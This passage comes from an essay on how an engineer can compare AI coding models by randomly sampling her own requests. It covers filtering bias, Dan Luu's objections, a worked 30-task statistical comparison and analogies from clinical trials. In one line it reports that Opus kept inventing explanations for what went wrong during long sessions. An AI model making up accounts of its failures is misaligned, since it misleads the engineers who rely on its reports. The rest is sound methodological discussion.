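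Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this second effect in tests of language understanding. For each of 18 models, they removed the questions that simple classifiers built on that model could answer, then tested all 18 models on the questions that remained. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Almost every model ranked several places lower on the questions filtered with that same model, and none ranked higher. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model was used to filter.

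These models were much smaller than today's coding agents and did a different kind of task, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size or the kind of task. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped select its items.

Human annotators also disagreed more often about the questions that survived the filtering. A task set built from failures in an engineer's work could similarly contain too many vague requests and wrong grades, since both produce failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research results. Its score rose to 95% after a researcher found faults in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive harness.

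Failures are still useful for improving a setup. Anthropic recommends that teams developing an agent start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes often have effects large enough to see in a small sample. An engineer who reads her failed runs may find that the agent keeps missing the same instruction. She can rewrite it and rerun the tasks, ideally with both the old and new wording, because some failed tasks would pass on a second run without the change.

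A task set can also help the engineer notice when her setup gets worse. Anthropic distinguishes tasks that an agent still struggles with from regression tasks, which it should nearly always pass. A drop in the score on regression tasks is a sign that something has broken. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* suggests running 20 to 50 real tasks on a schedule and after any change to the agent's instructions. These tasks don't have to represent her workload, because she is comparing her setup only with its own past results.

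### Dan Luu's objection

A comparison used to choose a tool needs stronger evidence, and Dan Luu doubts that a few tasks can provide it. In Luu's tests for *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, an instruction to write tersely seemed to help on one task and hurt on a closely related one. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 at speeding up a program, at a much lower cost, but did much worse at writing a program that plays a card game.

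Running the same tasks more times wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the answer seems to depend on the task. Luu thinks even five or ten evaluations are too few to draw a conclusion about programming in general.

Luu is right about programming in general, but, like Carlini, an engineer choosing a tool only needs to know what works for her. She can account for the differences between tasks by drawing them at random from her own requests. Unlike a few tasks that somebody thought of, a random sample will include tasks that favour each tool in about the proportions in which they occur in her work, and its margin of error will reflect how much results vary between tasks.

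Luu would find a summary score useful only if its tasks matched Luu's own mix of work exactly and Luu had to use one model for everything. A random sample of an engineer's own work roughly meets the first condition. An engineer who can switch tools between tasks doesn't meet the second, so she should compare the tools on each kind of work separately, which requires many more tasks.

A short task may also differ from the long job it stands for, which is a harder problem. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the card game. But when Luu directed models over many hours to build a very strong game-playing program, GPT did better, because Opus kept inventing explanations for what went wrong. An engineer who reduces her long sessions to single requests could likewise misjudge which model does better in those sessions. She can either continue some of the sampled tasks through the usual rounds of correction,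 which takes more time, or limit her conclusion to first attempts.

### Thirty tasks from a log

Suppose the example engineer wants to choose between two models, A and B, in her present harness. She logs her next 200 requests, whether or not the tool succeeds, and saves the exact wording and a snapshot of the code for each. The log contains 60 bug fixes, 80 refactorings and 60 questions about code, which is her usual mix. She then uses a random number generator to pick 9 bug fixes, 12 refactorings and 9 questions.

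Both models run in the same version of the harness, with the same settings, tools and instruction files. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the code, without the later history that contains her solution. She alternates between the two models.

Before the first run, she writes down that a result succeeds if she would merge the change as it stands or would have relied on the answer. A script removes the models' names and shuffles the 60 results before she reads them. She may still recognise a model by its style, but she is less likely to favour the one she hoped would win. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so she could also ask a colleague to grade some of the results.

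Her results are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 13 | 9 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 6 |

A succeeds on 22 of the 30 tasks, or 73%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 86%. B succeeds on 15, or 50%. Their results differ on 11 tasks, with A succeeding on nine and B on two, and the sign test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. By the usual standard of 0.05, she has not shown that A is better.

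She should nevertheless choose A for now if the two cost about the same, since A is more likely to be the better tool for her. She shouldn't expect A's full lead of 23 points to last, however, since a lead that large probably includes some luck. Suppose the differences between comparable models on work like hers follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. This figure is an assumption. The standard error of her measured lead is about 10.2 points, so her best estimate of the true lead is

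23.3 × 10² / (10² + 10.2²) ≈ 11 points.

On the same assumption, there is a 95% chance that A is better for her.

Nine bug fixes and nine questions are too few to show that A is better at each kind of work. The result also doesn't show which model a colleague should use, since the colleague may have a different codebase, write longer requests or accept rougher code. And 30 tasks could easily miss rare, serious failures.

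Her log is also limited to the work she thought of giving to an AI, and she may have worded her requests to suit the tool she was using at the time. If that tool was A, its lead could partly reflect her habits. That matters less if she plans to keep writing requests the same way.

### Evidence for a choice and evidence for a claim

A significance test limits how often people announce a difference that doesn't exist. But the engineer has to use one of the two models whether or not the result is significant, so what matters to her is how much she would lose by choosing the wrong one.

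Under the same assumptions, picking a model at random before the test would have given her a success rate 4 percentage points lower, on average, than always picking the better one, or 8 fewer successful tasks in every 200. After the test, choosing A is expected to fall short by only about 0.17 points, or a third of a task in 200, because B is unlikely to be better and, if it is, the difference is probably small. Even a perfect test would gain her no more than that third of a task, on average, over her next 200 requests. If she needs ten minutes to grade a result, comparing both models on 30 new tasks would take ten hours. She would do better to start using A and switch if its results disappoint her.

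Medical researchers have studied the same difference between a significance test and a decision. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* used data from a completed trial of a treatment that saved money and improved health to estimate what would have happened with fewer patients. With smaller samples, the results were statistically significant less often, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the treatment hardly changed.

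Some trials aim only to pick the better of two options. *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials* plans such trials by the chance of choosing the better treatment, and suggests at least 80%. If the observed results differ by no more than a set margin, doctors treat the options as equivalent and decide on cost or side effects. That picks the better treatment half the time, so the overall chance is

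*P*<sub>most</sub> = *P*<sub>correct</sub> + ½ *P*<sub>equi</sub>,

where *P*<sub>correct</sub> is the chance that the better option leads by more than the margin and *P*<sub>equi</sub> the chance that the results fall within it.

The engineer can use this formula to plan her own comparison. Suppose one tool is truly 10 points better, she sets a margin of 5 points, and results vary as much as in the earlier Real-SWE calculations. With 30 tasks, the better tool has about a 69% chance of leading by more than the margin, and there is a 24% chance that the two finish within it. She would therefore choose the better tool about 81% of the time (the 69% plus half of the 24%). A conventional significance test would need about 240 tasks to detect the same difference reliably.

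The right amount of testing also depends on how many people the decision affects. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* calculates that the best size for a trial grows roughly with the square root of the number of future patients. In its example, a trial isn't worth running for fewer than 3,000 patients, and doctors should decide based on what they already believe. By the same reasoning, a company choosing a tool for a thousand engineers should run far more tests than an engineer choosing only for herself. An engineer should also test far more if she has to sign a long contract or give the tool access to a production system, because she can't easily undo a mistake.

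A published claim also needs stronger evidence because the engineers with the most lopsided results are the most likely to post them. If 100 engineers each compared two equally good models and each had 11 disagreements, six or seven of them would get a split at least as lopsided as nine to two by chance, and readers would not hear from the others. Claiming that A is better for engineers in general would also require tasks from many engineers, because thirty more from the same log would only make the result for that one engineer more precise.

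### Renewing the tasks

The thirty tasks gradually become less useful. If both tools pass nearly all of them, the set can no longer show which is better. Fullscript already sees this with routine work. In its first comparison, all three Claude models solved every task in one category, and most of the differences came from a few deliberately tricky tasks. Adding hard tasks would reveal more differences, but the engineer would then have to weight the results by how often such tasks occur in her work.

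A set can also become too easy, less visibly, when it leaves out the larger jobs that newer models can handle. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single requests and didn't measure the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Engineers give better tools bigger jobs, so a log from last year may contain few of the requests they would make today.

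The engineer should replace the tasks sooner if she moves to another project or changes what she delegates. She should also do so if she has adjusted her instructions until these tasks passed, because the score then partly measures that tuning. Publishing the tasks, or letting a provider train on her sessions, could put the answers into a later model's training data.

The example engineer can update her task set instead of rebuilding it each time. Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash replay saved pull requests through different code-review agents and keep adding new cases. She could similarly keep adding to her log and replace ten of the thirty tasks every few months. She can keep old tasks that every tool passes in a separate set and rerun them to check whether an update has broken something.

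When a third model, C, comes out, she should run both A and C on a new random sample of her recent requests, which would be fairer than comparing C with A's old score of 73%. She chose A because it did well on those 30 tasks, so that score probably overstates its ability, just as a task set made up of failures makes the old tool look worse than it is.
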